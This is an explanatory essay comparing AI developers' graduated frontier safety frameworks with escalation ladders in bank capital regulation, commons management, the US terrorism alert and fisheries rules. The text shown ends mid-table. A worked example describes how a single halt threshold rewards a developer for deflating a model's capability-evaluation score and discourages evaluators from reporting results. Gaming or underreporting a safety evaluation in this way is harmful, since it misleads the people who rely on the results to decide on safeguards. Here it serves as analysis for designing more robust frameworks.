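# Graduated AI safety levels compared with staged escalation ladders in banking, fisheries and pandemic response

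## What is a graduated ladder, and why prefer it to one drastic rule?

An escalation ladder is a series of levels, each with its own trigger and each intended to bring a stronger response than the one below. A trigger is an observed condition that moves something from one level to another, such as a fall in a bank's capital, a drop in the count of spawning fish, or hospital beds filling up in a region. Authorities in banking, fisheries and public health have used ladders for decades. US supervisors, for instance, sort banks into zones by how much capital they hold. More recently, several AI developers have written ladders for their own models. The alternative is a single drastic rule, which requires no action until a certain line is crossed and then requires the full response at once.

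A single drastic rule creates a cliff, a point where a small change in the trigger brings a very large change in the response. If a regulator closes a fishery whenever the stock falls below 10,000 tonnes, a drop from 10,001 tonnes to 9,999 costs the fleet its season. Under a ramp, the response changes in proportion to the trigger, so a stock one tenth smaller means a permitted catch one tenth smaller. A graduated ladder can resemble either. One with many small steps works almost like a ramp, but one that requires only paperwork at its first two levels and closes the business at the third still has a cliff at the third level.

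In AI, the trigger is usually a capability threshold, a description of what a model can do that would call for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give a person with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon. A developer sets out its thresholds, how it tests for them and the safeguards it will then apply in a document called a frontier safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one. Some safeguards limit misuse by the model's users, while others protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Many people describe protection against theft using the RAND security levels, a scale named after the US research institute that runs from SL1 (protection against amateurs) to SL5 (protection against the most capable states). The most drastic response in a framework is a halt clause, a written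 commitment to stop developing or deploying a model until stated safeguards exist. OpenAI attaches one to its highest threshold.

Five tests help to tell a working ladder from a list of labels.

1. Is the response specified? A specified response is an action that the authors wrote down in advance, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether anyone took it.
2. Can the actor afford it? An affordable step is one whose cost the party that must act can bear while carrying on its main activity. A bank that skips a dividend is still a bank.
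3. How large is the jump from the level below? A ladder can have cheap lower levels and still hide a cliff further up.
4. Is the response automatic or discretionary? Where somebody has to decide to apply it, there is room for forbearance, an authority's decision not to apply a response that its rules call for or allow.
5. Is there a way back down? Without one, officials may hesitate to raise the level at all, or raise it and leave it there.

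The tests can conflict. A step mild enough for anyone to tolerate may do very little, and a bad measurement will sometimes trigger an automatic response.

### The US terrorism alert: five colours and little to do

From March 2002 to April 2011, the US government used a colour-coded terrorism alert called the Homeland Security Advisory System. Its five levels ran from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). The Secretary of Homeland Security set the national level after consulting other senior officials, based on intelligence and a view of how vulnerable likely targets were. The system had no fixed condition for raising the level from yellow to orange.

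The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories about three periods of orange alert between March 2003 and January 2004. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), respondents had generally received neither specific threat information nor guidance on what to do, and many had first heard of the change from the news. Most of the federal agencies added few new measures at orange because they ran at high security whatever the colour, while the states varied in how much they added. The Department of Homeland Security had not written down its procedures for changing the level or notifying others of the change. Its officials said they had found it hard to draft notification rules that left them enough flexibility.

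The public had even less guidance. In November 2010, with the country at yellow and all flights at orange, DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* page (2010) recommended that everyone put together an emergency kit and a family plan, stay informed, stay vigilant and report anything suspicious, all of which a household could also do at green.

By then a task force had reviewed the system, and Fran Townsend, one of its two chairs, had presented the findings in a conference call. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*, the colours had worked poorly for the public but reasonably well for police, fire crews and other first responders, who had worked constantly with the department to settle what each level meant for them. The level also went up without any real system for bringing it down. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily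 Report* noted when the review began that the government had never lowered it to green or blue, and one council member complained that New York and Washington had in effect been at orange permanently. The task force split evenly over whether to keep graded levels. If the Secretary did keep them, it wanted three instead of five, alerts for particular regions or industries, and actions that people could take. Officials would have to justify keeping an alert in force.

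So the system did badly on the first and fifth tests, and the two failures are connected. When a level isn't tied to a definite action, an official loses almost nothing by keeping it high, but could end their career by lowering it the week before an attack. First responders had agreed beforehand how to respond to the colours and found them somewhat useful, which suggests that the colours themselves were not the main problem.

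### Why a regulator with only a drastic sanction seldom uses it

The best-known argument for small steps comes from research on how government agencies regulate firms. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed an enforcement pyramid. An inspector starts with persuasion, at the wide base. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then moves up to a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a plant shutdown or suspended licence, and finally, at the narrow tip, permanent loss of the licence. The width of each layer shows how much of the agency's enforcement happens there.

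Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a threat works only if the firm believes it. Many agencies have only one effective power, to suspend or withdraw a licence. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air, the station can safely ignore its warnings about anything short of an extraordinary offence, because politicians would not stand for the penalty and most people would think it unjust. A very strict law then produces very little regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite see the same problem in criminal justice. Where rape carries the death penalty, jurors who find that excessive will not convict, and where drunk driving means compulsory prison, many police officers decline to make the arrest.

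They also describe a regulator that has only two penalties for five offences, A to E, in rising order of seriousness. The public thinks one penalty is right for C and the other for D. Offences A and B then go unpunished, since either penalty would be too harsh. The penalty for E is too light, and a bold enough firm may work out that E is worth committing. Adding milder and harsher penalties closes both gaps.

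Regulators can move down the pyramid as well as up. Ayres and Braithwaite build on work by the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled enforcement as a repeated game in which the regulator and the firm can each cooperate or cheat. The regulator does well by cooperating until the firm cheats, then punishing it, then forgiving it as soon as it complies again. If the punishment never ended, the firm would gain nothing by reforming.

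The evidence is thinner than the idea's fame suggests. Braithwaite and colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by their enforcement habits and found a cluster with enormous powers that they hardly ever used. Ayres and Braithwaite later called these agencies "benign big guns" and conjectured that the powers worked by staying in the background, but conceded that the data could not show whether such agencies achieved more than others. Awkwardly, the cluster included the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, whose main weapon was the power to revoke licences. If a power to take stations off the air goes unused, broadcasters may fear it enough to behave, or they may know that nobody will ever use it. In an earlier seminar paper, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite described the theory as tentative and asked for fieldwork on how agencies come to look invincible.

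Ayres and Braithwaite also think that a severe sanction at the top of the pyramid is what makes persuasion work at the bottom, and that removing it would leave less room for persuasion. But a harsher last resort evidently does not help in every setting. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* discusses research on resistance to governments, where disciplined nonviolent movements have succeeded about twice as often as armed ones and a violent wing makes a movement less effective. For a regulator, though, the main problem with a drastic sanction is that it is so often the only one available.

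### Small first penalties, and penalties that grow

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, found a similar pattern among people who police themselves. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) examined communities that had shared irrigation water, forests or pastures for generations, and in some cases for centuries. Their penalties typically ranged from trivial fines to banishment. Ostrom had spent 15 years studying city police forces and knew the standard economic view that a penalty has to outweigh the gain from the offence. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalled being puzzled that the first fine was often far too small to deter anybody.

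Ostrom argued that the first fine gives the offender information. The offender learns that the neighbours noticed, and would therefore notice others too, which makes it safer to keep obeying the rules. The offender also learns that the group still trusts them. A heavy fine on a farmer who broke a rule once, in a bad year, might only cause resentment. Penalties rise for people who keep offending.

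Evidence on whether the pattern holds elsewhere comes from Michael Cox, a graduate student who coded 33 studies of Ostrom's eight "design principles", of which graduated sanctions are the fifth. About 73% of the studies were moderately or highly supportive, and one was strongly negative. This is decent support for the eight principles as a package, but it doesn't show how much graduated sanctions contribute, which might be a lot or hardly anything.

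If every breach carries the same maximum penalty, the penalty gives someone who has already decided to break the rule no reason to limit the harm. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars and may as well steal 5,000. Stigler argued for marginal deterrence, which means that the expected penalty should rise with each increase in harm, so that the larger offence is never more attractive than the smaller one. In later theoretical work, *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) conclude that the expected penalty for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm and that some very minor acts should be legal, so the best lowest rung of a ladder may be no response.

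These arguments all concern misconduct, but nobody has done anything wrong when a model crosses a capability threshold by turning out to be good at virology. The developer also has to impose the response on itself, whereas a mining company faces outside inspectors. Ayres and Braithwaite's point about credibility still seems to apply, perhaps more strongly, since an agency that will not close somebody else's television station would presumably be even slower to close its own. Stigler's point also applies, because if the full response is required at the threshold, the rule gives a developer just past it no further reason to stop. Ostrom's point fits less easily, because irrigators meet every day, break small rules often and have years to learn who is reliable.

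### A worked example

A calculation with illustrative figures shows when a smaller step is useful. A developer suspects that a model has crossed a dangerous line and puts the probability at *p*. Halting causes a loss of 100 either way. It averts a harm of 200 if the model has crossed the line and nothing if it has not. The expected benefit is therefore 200*p*, so halting is better than doing nothing only when 200*p* exceeds 100, which means *p* must be above 1/2.

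A framework could also include a milder first step, such as restricting the model to customers whose identity the developer has checked. This step causes a loss of 10 and averts 60 of the same harm, so it is worthwhile when 60*p* exceeds 10, or when *p* is above 1/6. When *p* is between 1/6 and 1/2, a developer whose framework contains only the halt will do nothing. On these numbers, doing nothing is better than halting, but restricting access would be better still.

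| Probability that the model has crossed the line | Net value of the halt | Net value of the first step | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −80 | −4 | Neither |
| 0.3 | −40 | +8 | First step |
| 0.6 | +20 | +26 | First step |
| 0.8 | +60 | +38 | Halt |

In the third row, the halt's expected benefit exceeds its cost, but the first step still does better. Compared with the first step, the halt averts an extra 140 of harm at an extra cost of 90, so it is the better choice only when 140*p* exceeds 90, or when *p* is above 9/14 (about 0.64). A ladder with both responses does at least as well as either alone at every probability, provided the developer moves up when it should.

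The example also assumes that the developer would bear all of the harm. Suppose instead that most of it would fall on strangers and the developer counts only a quarter of the total. Halting would then lose the developer 100 and prevent at most 50 of the harm it counts, so halting would not be worthwhile for it even if it were certain of the danger. The first step would lose it 10 and prevent 15, so that step would still be worthwhile if the probability of danger were above 2/3. This is the main reason to ask whether an actor can bear the losses from a step. A rule that requires people to act against their own interest has to be enforced, and where nobody can enforce it, a response with small losses may be the only one that happens.

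A cliff also gives developers a reason to distort the measurement. Suppose a test scores models from 0 to 100 and the halt applies from 50 upwards. A developer loses nothing at a score of 49 and 100 units at a score of 50. If it can lower its score from 50 to 49 at a loss of 5, perhaps by trying less hard to draw out what the model can do, it comes out 95 ahead. Under a ramp that adds a loss of 2 for every point, a score of 50 still means a loss of 100, but lowering the score by one point saves only 2 and leaves the developer 3 worse off. A ladder of ten steps, each adding a loss of 10, falls in between. Slipping under one step saves 10 at a loss of 5, so the temptation remains, but the developer escapes only a tenth of the response.

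If the developer keeps the score at 49 by making the model less dangerous, the rule has worked. But a single drastic threshold equally rewards changes that keep the score down without reducing the danger. It may also discourage people from reporting what they find. Ayres and Braithwaite write that in coal mines and nursing homes, inspectors who arrived as tough enforcers learned little, while those who arrived as friendly persuaders picked up tips from the staff. An evaluator at an AI company who knows that one bad result will stop the firm's main project is probably under similar pressure to stay quiet.

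### The case for a single bright line

The arithmetic favoured the ladder partly because it assumed that the cheap step averts 60. If the step averts only 15, it is worth taking only when the probability of the danger is above 10/15, or 2/3, which makes it a worse first move than the halt. If it averts 8, it is never worth taking. Some dangers have no good partial remedy, and a graduated response to them mostly spends money on the appearance of action. For example, a lock that keeps out amateurs won't stop a foreign intelligence service, and nobody can recall model weights once a thief has copied them.

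Small steps also make delay easier to justify. At a probability of 0.8, the halt was worth 60 and the first step 38, so a developer that takes the first step and puts off the halt gives up 22, yet it can still say it is following its framework. Ayres and Braithwaite cite modelling by Langbein and Kerwin in which a firm gains by holding out even when compliance is cheap, because whenever enforcement is a negotiation, waiting postpones the cost and may win concessions. Their remedy is to make holding out expensive through rising penalties and more frequent inspections. That is reasonable for a regulator, but when a company has built the ladder for itself, there is no outside party to apply this pressure.

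A rule without exceptions can make a threat more believable than a range of options can. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such a rule to an army that burns the bridges behind it, so the enemy sees that retreat is impossible and plans accordingly. They put non-discretionary punishment at the top of a second pyramid, of strategies for a whole industry, and accept that it makes regulation more rigid and hostile. A single line is also easier to police than five levels, each with its own wording, because everyone can remember it and there is less to argue over. The task force on the terrorism alert likewise wanted fewer colours.

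Ostrom also describes a case that favors strict enforcement. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka was stealing from the common forest. The inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy, and the forest survived. In Shiwa, during a severe drought, a farmer who broke a dike to take water could do great harm in one night, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together and watched one another until the emergency was over. Ostrom concluded that full compliance is essential where a single breach does enough damage and the private gain from it is large enough. A small first fine can teach people to comply next time, but that is too late if the first breach does damage that nobody can repair.

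How far this carries over to AI depends on two features of Shiwa. First, a dike is either broken or whole, and any farmer can see which. Whether a model gives "serious help" to a would-be poisoner is a matter of judgement. If a strict rule makes that judgement alone trigger a halt, the temptation to shade the result is greatest there. Second, the farmers watched each other, whereas a company that sets its own limit can later change it. A framework could still combine the two designs, with automatic steps that cause little disruption at the lower levels and a fixed limit at the top that somebody else enforces. US law treats a bank that is running out of capital in roughly this way.

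## How do bank capital zones escalate, and did the steps work?

In December 1991 the US Congress created prompt corrective action (PCA), a system of restrictions that bank regulators must apply. Regulators sort every bank with insured deposits into one of five zones according to its capital. The restrictions get heavier with each lower zone, and in the lowest the regulator normally has 90 days to take the bank away from its owners.

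Congress had just seen a decade of forbearance, in which regulators let failing lenders stay open. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took in short-term savings and lent them out as fixed-rate mortgages lasting up to 30 years. When interest rates soared around 1980, many thrifts were paying savers more than they earned from borrowers, and at market prices much of the industry was insolvent. Between 1980 and 1982 their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, cut their minimum capital from 5% to 3% and relaxed the accounting rules rather than close the worst of them. One reason was that the fund insuring their deposits could not afford so many closures.

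Waiting to act on insolvent thrifts raised the cost of the clean-up. Owners of an insolvent thrift have already lost their whole investment, so they lose nothing more if a reckless property loan fails, and the loan might save the thrift if it succeeds. Many thrifts made such loans. By the end of the 1990s, the clean-up had cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

Regulators were patient with commercial banks too. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), published eight months before the law passed, sampled 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. The agencies had wide discretion over which powers to use and preferred to work informally with bankers, so they rarely moved above the base of the enforcement pyramid.

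PCA removed part of that discretion. The stated purpose of the statute, section 1831o in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, is to resolve banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund", which pays depositors when a bank fails. So PCA can succeed even when a bank closes, provided it closes before the fund has to cover its losses.

### What capital is, and where the lines fall

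A bank's capital is what would be left for its owners if it sold everything at the value in its books and repaid everyone it owed. It is not a store of cash. A bank with $1,000 million of loans and other assets that owes its depositors $910 million has $90 million of capital. If borrowers fail to repay $10 million, the bank still owes depositors $910 million, so its capital falls to $80 million. Once losses pass $90 million, somebody other than the owners has to bear the excess.

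Regulators compare a bank's capital with its size in two ways. The leverage ratio divides capital by average total assets. Risk-based ratios divide it by risk-weighted assets, which leave out the safest holdings, such as Treasury bonds, and count an ordinary business loan in full. The three risk-based ratios use different measures of capital because some kinds absorb losses better than others. Common equity tier 1 is mostly ordinary shares and retained profits, tier 1 adds certain preferred shares, and total capital also includes items such as long-term debt that ranks behind depositors.

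As of July 2026, *Capital measures and capital categories* in the eCFR, the online federal rulebook, set the following thresholds for national banks.

| Zone | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
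| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

A bank stays in either of the top two zones only if it meets all of that zone's minimum capital ratios. A bank under a formal order to hold a specific level of capital can't count as well capitalised, however good its ratios.

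The two most recent changes mostly affect the top of the ladder. Small banks with simple businesses can skip the risk-based ratios and use a single, higher leverage ratio. *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), issued jointly by the three federal bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC), cut that ratio from 9% to 8% from 1 July 2026. It also gave a bank that stops meeting the conditions four quarters to recover instead of two, with a limit of eight quarters in five years. Even at 8%, these banks hold more capital against their total assets than the 5% in the table. In December 2025, regulators moved a stricter leverage test for the largest banking groups' subsidiary banks out of the "well capitalised" definition and into a separate buffer.

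### What each zone requires

Some responses follow from the zone itself, while others depend on the regulator's judgement.

| Zone | Mandatory | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalised | Treating an unsafe bank as adequately capitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | The same dividend rule; no brokered deposits without a waiver | For an unsafe bank, restrictions from the next zone down |
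| Undercapitalised | Capital restoration plan; limits on growth and expansion; no brokered deposits | Any measure from the next zone down |
| Significantly undercapitalised | At least one measure from a statutory list; no executive bonuses or raises without approval | Which measures to choose, and how many |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tight limits on activities; receivership within 90 days unless regulators document a better course | Alternatives to receivership, for 90 days at a time |

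Brokered deposits are savings that a broker collects from across the country and places with whichever bank pays the most interest. A weak bank can use them to grow very fast, so regulators start restricting them when a bank is only "adequately capitalized", one zone above "undercapitalized".

An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit its capital restoration plan, and the regulator generally has 60 days to rule on it. The plan must set capital targets for each year and rest on realistic assumptions. Any company that controls the bank has to guarantee that the bank will comply with the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank can't let its average assets grow from one quarter to the next. The bank also needs approval to open branches, make acquisitions or enter new lines of business.

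A bank that fails to produce or carry out an acceptable plan gets the same treatment as a significantly undercapitalised one. The regulator must then choose from a list of measures. The law presumes that it will force a share sale or merger, cap the interest the bank pays on deposits and restrict dealings with affiliated companies, unless it decides that these steps would not help. It can also order the bank to shrink or drop risky activities, call a new board election, or dismiss directors and senior managers.

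Once a bank becomes critically undercapitalised, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, normally the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which takes over the bank and sells or winds down what is left. The regulator can try something else only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why the alternative would work better. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the zone, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, a working plan, healthy or improving earnings and a falling share of bad loans, and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC must both certify that they do not expect it to fail.

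### One bank on the way down

Suppose the bank with $90 million of capital, Millbrook, has $800 million of risk-weighted assets and holds all its capital as common equity. All its losses come from loans that count in full toward risk-weighted assets. The last column shows how much new capital Millbrook would need to get back to 8%, the line for "adequately capitalised".

| Losses so far ($m) | Capital left ($m) | Total capital ratio | Capital as share of all assets | Zone | New capital needed ($m) |
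|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 11.3% | 9.0% | Well capitalised | 0 |
| 15 | 75 | 9.6% | 7.6% | Adequately capitalised | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 7.8% | 6.2% | Undercapitalised | 2 |
| 46 | 44 | 5.8% | 4.6% | Significantly undercapitalised | 16 |
| 72 | 18 | 2.5% | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalised | 40 |

When Millbrook first becomes undercapitalised, it needs about $2 million in new capital, which its existing owners could probably find. At the next level it needs $16 million. By the time the deadline for receivership starts to run, an investor would have to put in more than twice the capital the bank has left. The sequence makes sense only if the early steps work, because the later steps require more capital when the bank has less to offer investors.

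Small Business Bank, a one-office bank in Lenexa, Kansas, went through the last stages of the escalation ladder in 2026. It had total assets of $73 million (FDIC, 2026). The Federal Reserve had issued it a cease-and-desist order in 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Prompt Corrective Action Directive Issued Upon Consent* (2026), dated 29 June (Federal Reserve, 2026), classed the bank as significantly undercapitalised as of 18 June. Banking Dive reported that the bank had 30 days to sell shares, find a buyer or take other measures to restore its capital.

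The bank did not get the full 30 days. The Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner (2026) closed it on 17 July, after continuing losses had left it critically undercapitalised. The bank's office reopened the following Monday as a branch of another Kansas bank, and depositors automatically became that bank's customers. So the 90 days limit how long regulators can wait, and they can act much sooner if they have a buyer ready.

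### The buffer above the zones

A gentler set of steps starts above the official minimums. After the financial crisis, regulators in the US and elsewhere added a capital conservation buffer, normally 2.5 percentage points on top of each minimum risk-based ratio. A bank's capital may fall into the buffer, but the further it falls, the less of its recent earnings the bank can pay out in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses.

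A bank more than 2.5 percentage points above its minimum capital ratio faces no limit on payouts. Below that, the share of earnings it may pay out falls to 60%, 40%, 20% and finally zero, with a new step every 0.625 points. The limit therefore tightens gradually, much like fishing rules that lower the permitted catch as a stock declines. If Millbrook has lost $11 million, its total capital ratio is just over 10%, so it is still well capitalised. But it is only about 2 points above the 8% minimum, so it can pay out no more than 60% of its earnings. Its shareholders receive less, while the bank goes on lending as before.

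In practice, the US limits tightened more abruptly than the steps suggested because of how the rule defined earnings. It originally measured recent earnings after subtracting what the bank had already paid out over the year. A bank that had distributed all its profits therefore had no earnings left under the formula, and a limit of 60% of earnings would have allowed it to pay out nothing. Such a bank would have gone from no limit to a complete ban by losing a small part of its buffer. Regulators noticed the problem when the pandemic arrived in March 2020 and changed the formula so that average income over the past year could count instead.

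### What happened after 2007

PCA faced no serious test in its first 15 years. No US bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. In the financial crisis that followed, more than 300 banks failed by the end of 2010, and the Deposit Insurance Fund fell from a balance of about $50 billion to a deficit of almost $21 billion at its lowest point.

The main study of how the ladder performed is GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), which Congress ordered. GAO (by then renamed the Government Accountability Office) tracked all 569 banks that fell into one of the three lower zones between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and another 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund. Of the rest, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and only 30 were open with neither problem.

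That record looks very poor, though the cut-off date makes it look somewhat worse than it was. More than a third of the banks had entered the lower zones in the final year of the study, so they had little time to recover before it ended, and they were trying to raise money in a deep slump. The regulators told GAO that PCA was not designed for a downturn that fast. Nearly half of the failures came after two quarters or less in the lower zones, which is barely long enough to write a restoration plan and get a response.

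The losses are harder to excuse, because all 270 failures cost the fund money and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. The typical failed bank did not have the margin that the 2% line was supposed to leave. If the accounts were accurate, closing a bank with capital equal to 2% of its assets should cost the fund little or nothing. At Millbrook, which had about $928 million of assets when it became critically undercapitalised, a loss at the median rate would be about $257 million. Some of that would come from a forced sale in a bad market, but most of it would probably be because the loans were worth far less than the books showed.

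GAO also compared these banks with 25 that failed without entering the lower zones first, whose median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through PCA, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence either way, because the 25 banks were also subject to the law, were larger on average, and were more likely to have run short of cash suddenly. There is also no way to observe what losses the other 270 would have caused under the looser rules of the 1980s.

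GAO's evidence on timing is more damaging, because 108 of the 270 banks skipped the "undercapitalised" zone and first appeared in one of the two below it. Examiners had usually seen trouble coming. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failure, and the median gap between listing and failure was 631 days. But capital falls late because banks record many losses only when they admit that borrowers won't repay. In early 2008, many of the banks that later failed still had respectable capital, even though bad loans and repossessed property made up 4.5% of assets at banks in that group, compared with 1.25% at healthy ones.

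Early warnings did not reliably lead to early action. When a bank failure costs the fund more than a set amount, the agency's inspector general must report on why the bank failed and how supervisors acted. GAO used these loss reviews and similar evaluations to study 136 failed banks. Among 60 that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action outside PCA until the last 180 days before failure, and 28% had received none until the last 90. For later failures, the figures fell to about 22% and 8%, so supervisors did get quicker. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had applied PCA appropriately, but that its dependence on capital and the speed of the collapse had limited what it could do.

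The law left regulators little room to hesitate once a bank had crossed a capital threshold, so their forbearance shifted to the period before the bank crossed it.

### The banks that stayed away

A study of banks that fell into the lower zones misses those that raised capital to avoid them, and PCA may have most of its effect on those banks. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to reduce the chance of triggering mandatory action. Aggarwal and Jacques (2001), in *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk*, modelled banks' capital and risk together in the years after the law passed. They found that banks raised their capital ratios without taking on more credit risk to compensate, which is what Congress wanted. But the economy was recovering and new international capital rules were arriving at the same time, so it is hard to say how much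 of the change was due to PCA.

In mid-2025, small banks using the simplified leverage ratio had a median ratio of 11.9%, compared with a requirement of 9%. This more recent figure is also consistent with banks holding extra capital for fear of falling below the requirement, but they may have had other reasons for caution.

Silicon Valley Bank also failed despite staying well above the lines. At the end of 2022 it had $209 billion in assets and a leverage ratio of around 8%, compared with the 5% required for a well capitalised bank. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Because it classed most of them as bonds it would hold to maturity, accounting rules let it keep those at roughly what it had paid. Their market value was about $15 billion lower, and the bank's entire equity was about $16 billion. Deducting that loss would have left equity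 of around 0.5% of assets, far below the 2% line.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on selling securities and a plan to raise capital. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money. They took out $42 billion on 9 March and had asked for about $100 billion more when the state regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for its peers, yet it had stayed in the top capital zone. Even a correct classification a week earlier might have done little, because the bank would have had 45 days to submit a plan and the run took only two.

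### Better triggers, and why they are awkward

GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers to force earlier action. Of the 29 regulators, researchers and industry figures it surveyed, 23 wanted to change prompt corrective action (PCA). Their favourite options were to adjust the capital thresholds for the riskiness of a bank's business, raise all the thresholds, or add a second trigger such as loan quality. According to American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels*, bankers welcomed the report as support for their complaint that supervisors cared too much about capital. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, proposed a ratio comparing a bank's bad assets with the resources available to cover them, and argued that depositors could also use it as a warning.

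An earlier trigger catches more healthy banks. In GAO's model, a one-standard-deviation rise in bad loans raised the chance of failure over the next year from 2.8% to 7.8%, so more than nine in ten such banks would still survive the year. Ordering all of them to find new shareholders would be excessive, but asking for a plan or pausing their growth might be reasonable. PCA includes mild responses like these, but the trigger for them usually comes late.

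As of July 2026, the five zones were still based on capital levels. Regulators can treat a bank as if it were one zone lower when they find it unsafe, but they must first give notice and offer a hearing, and they can't use this power to move a bank into the critical zone. Any other action before a bank crosses a capital threshold depends on ordinary supervision. In August 2026, two of the agencies finalised new standards for that supervision. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the standards direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. The change will help if it gets examiners to bad loans sooner, but it could also lead them to overlook the management failings that often come before loans go bad.

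### Is receivership a cliff?

When Millbrook has lost $71 million, its capital is 2.05% of its assets. Another $1 million loss lowers that to 1.94%, below the 2% threshold, and the shareholders lose the bank within 90 days unless the regulators document a better course. The bank's managers therefore have a strong incentive to delay admitting a bad $1 million loan if they can, and they also prepare the bank's accounts.

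The steps before closure are mostly specified, and the early ones are manageable. An outsider can check from published accounts whether an undercapitalised bank has grown or paid a dividend, and a bank that has done neither can still take deposits and make loans. The steps for weaker banks are less specific and harder to meet. For a significantly undercapitalised bank, the statutory list is broad and ends with any other action the regulator thinks would work better. The presumed remedy is selling shares, which requires investors to buy them knowing that a closure would wipe them out. On paper, a bank leaves a zone when its capital ratios recover, but each loss makes recovery harder.

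Congress kept the step at 2% abrupt because owners with almost nothing at stake are most tempted to gamble, and a gentler step would give them more time to do it. The fixed deadline also helps reluctant officials act. Regulators told GAO that the deadline supported state authorities, who often faced heavy pressure to wait, in closing banks. They also said the advance notice let buyers inspect the books and bid more.

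The drop is bearable because it falls mainly on owners and managers. The FDIC has money to pay insured depositors, legal power to take over, and long practice in selling a bank's branches and loans over a weekend. Most customers of a small failed bank notice little change other than the bank's new name. In *Federal regulators close United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure since 2024*, Duster (2026) counted that closure as the seventh US bank failure of the year.

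A bank with one office and $73 million in assets can expect regulators to apply the rule as written, but this is less certain for big banks. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, its shareholders lost their money, but within two days the government had promised to protect every depositor, including those far above the insurance limit, because it feared runs on other banks.

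## How do fishing rules cut catches as a stock declines?

Many fisheries limit fishing with a formula, called a harvest control rule, rather than the kind of zones that bank regulators use. Scientists estimate the size of the stock, usually once a year, and put the estimate into the formula, which gives the amount of fishing to allow. In most versions, a smaller stock means less fishing.

The formula uses spawning biomass, which is the total weight of the fish old enough to breed, and fishing mortality, written F, which measures how hard boats fish the stock. F is an instantaneous rate, similar to continuously compounded interest. If nothing else kills any fish that year, an F of 0.30 means that boats take 1 − e^−0.30, or about 26%, of the fish rather than 30%. Managers can influence F, usually by setting a total allowable catch for the year and dividing it among countries or boats. They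 can't set biomass directly, because it also depends on food, predators and the weather.

### Three formulas

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments around the northeast Atlantic on how much their boats should catch. Its *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) gives the standard rule for long-lived species with good data, which uses a target fishing rate and a trigger biomass. The target, FMSY, is the fishing mortality rate (F) that produces the largest long-term catch. The trigger biomass is roughly the bottom of the range in which a stock fluctuates when boats fish at the target.

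- At or above the trigger biomass, F = FMSY.
- Below it, F = FMSY × (spawning biomass ÷ trigger biomass).

Suppose the target F is 0.30 and the trigger biomass is 100,000 tonnes. With 80,000 tonnes of spawning fish, F is 0.30 × 0.8, or 0.24. With 50,000 tonnes, it is 0.15. The table compares this with a rule that allows full fishing down to 40,000 tonnes and none below. The catches in the table are approximate because the calculation ignores natural deaths and assumes that boats catch only spawning fish. It also leaves out an extra cut that ICES makes for very depleted stocks.

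| Spawning biomass (tonnes) | F, ICES formula | Catch (tonnes) | F, closure rule | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 0.30 | 31,100 | 0.30 | 31,100 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 25,900 | 0.30 | 25,900 |
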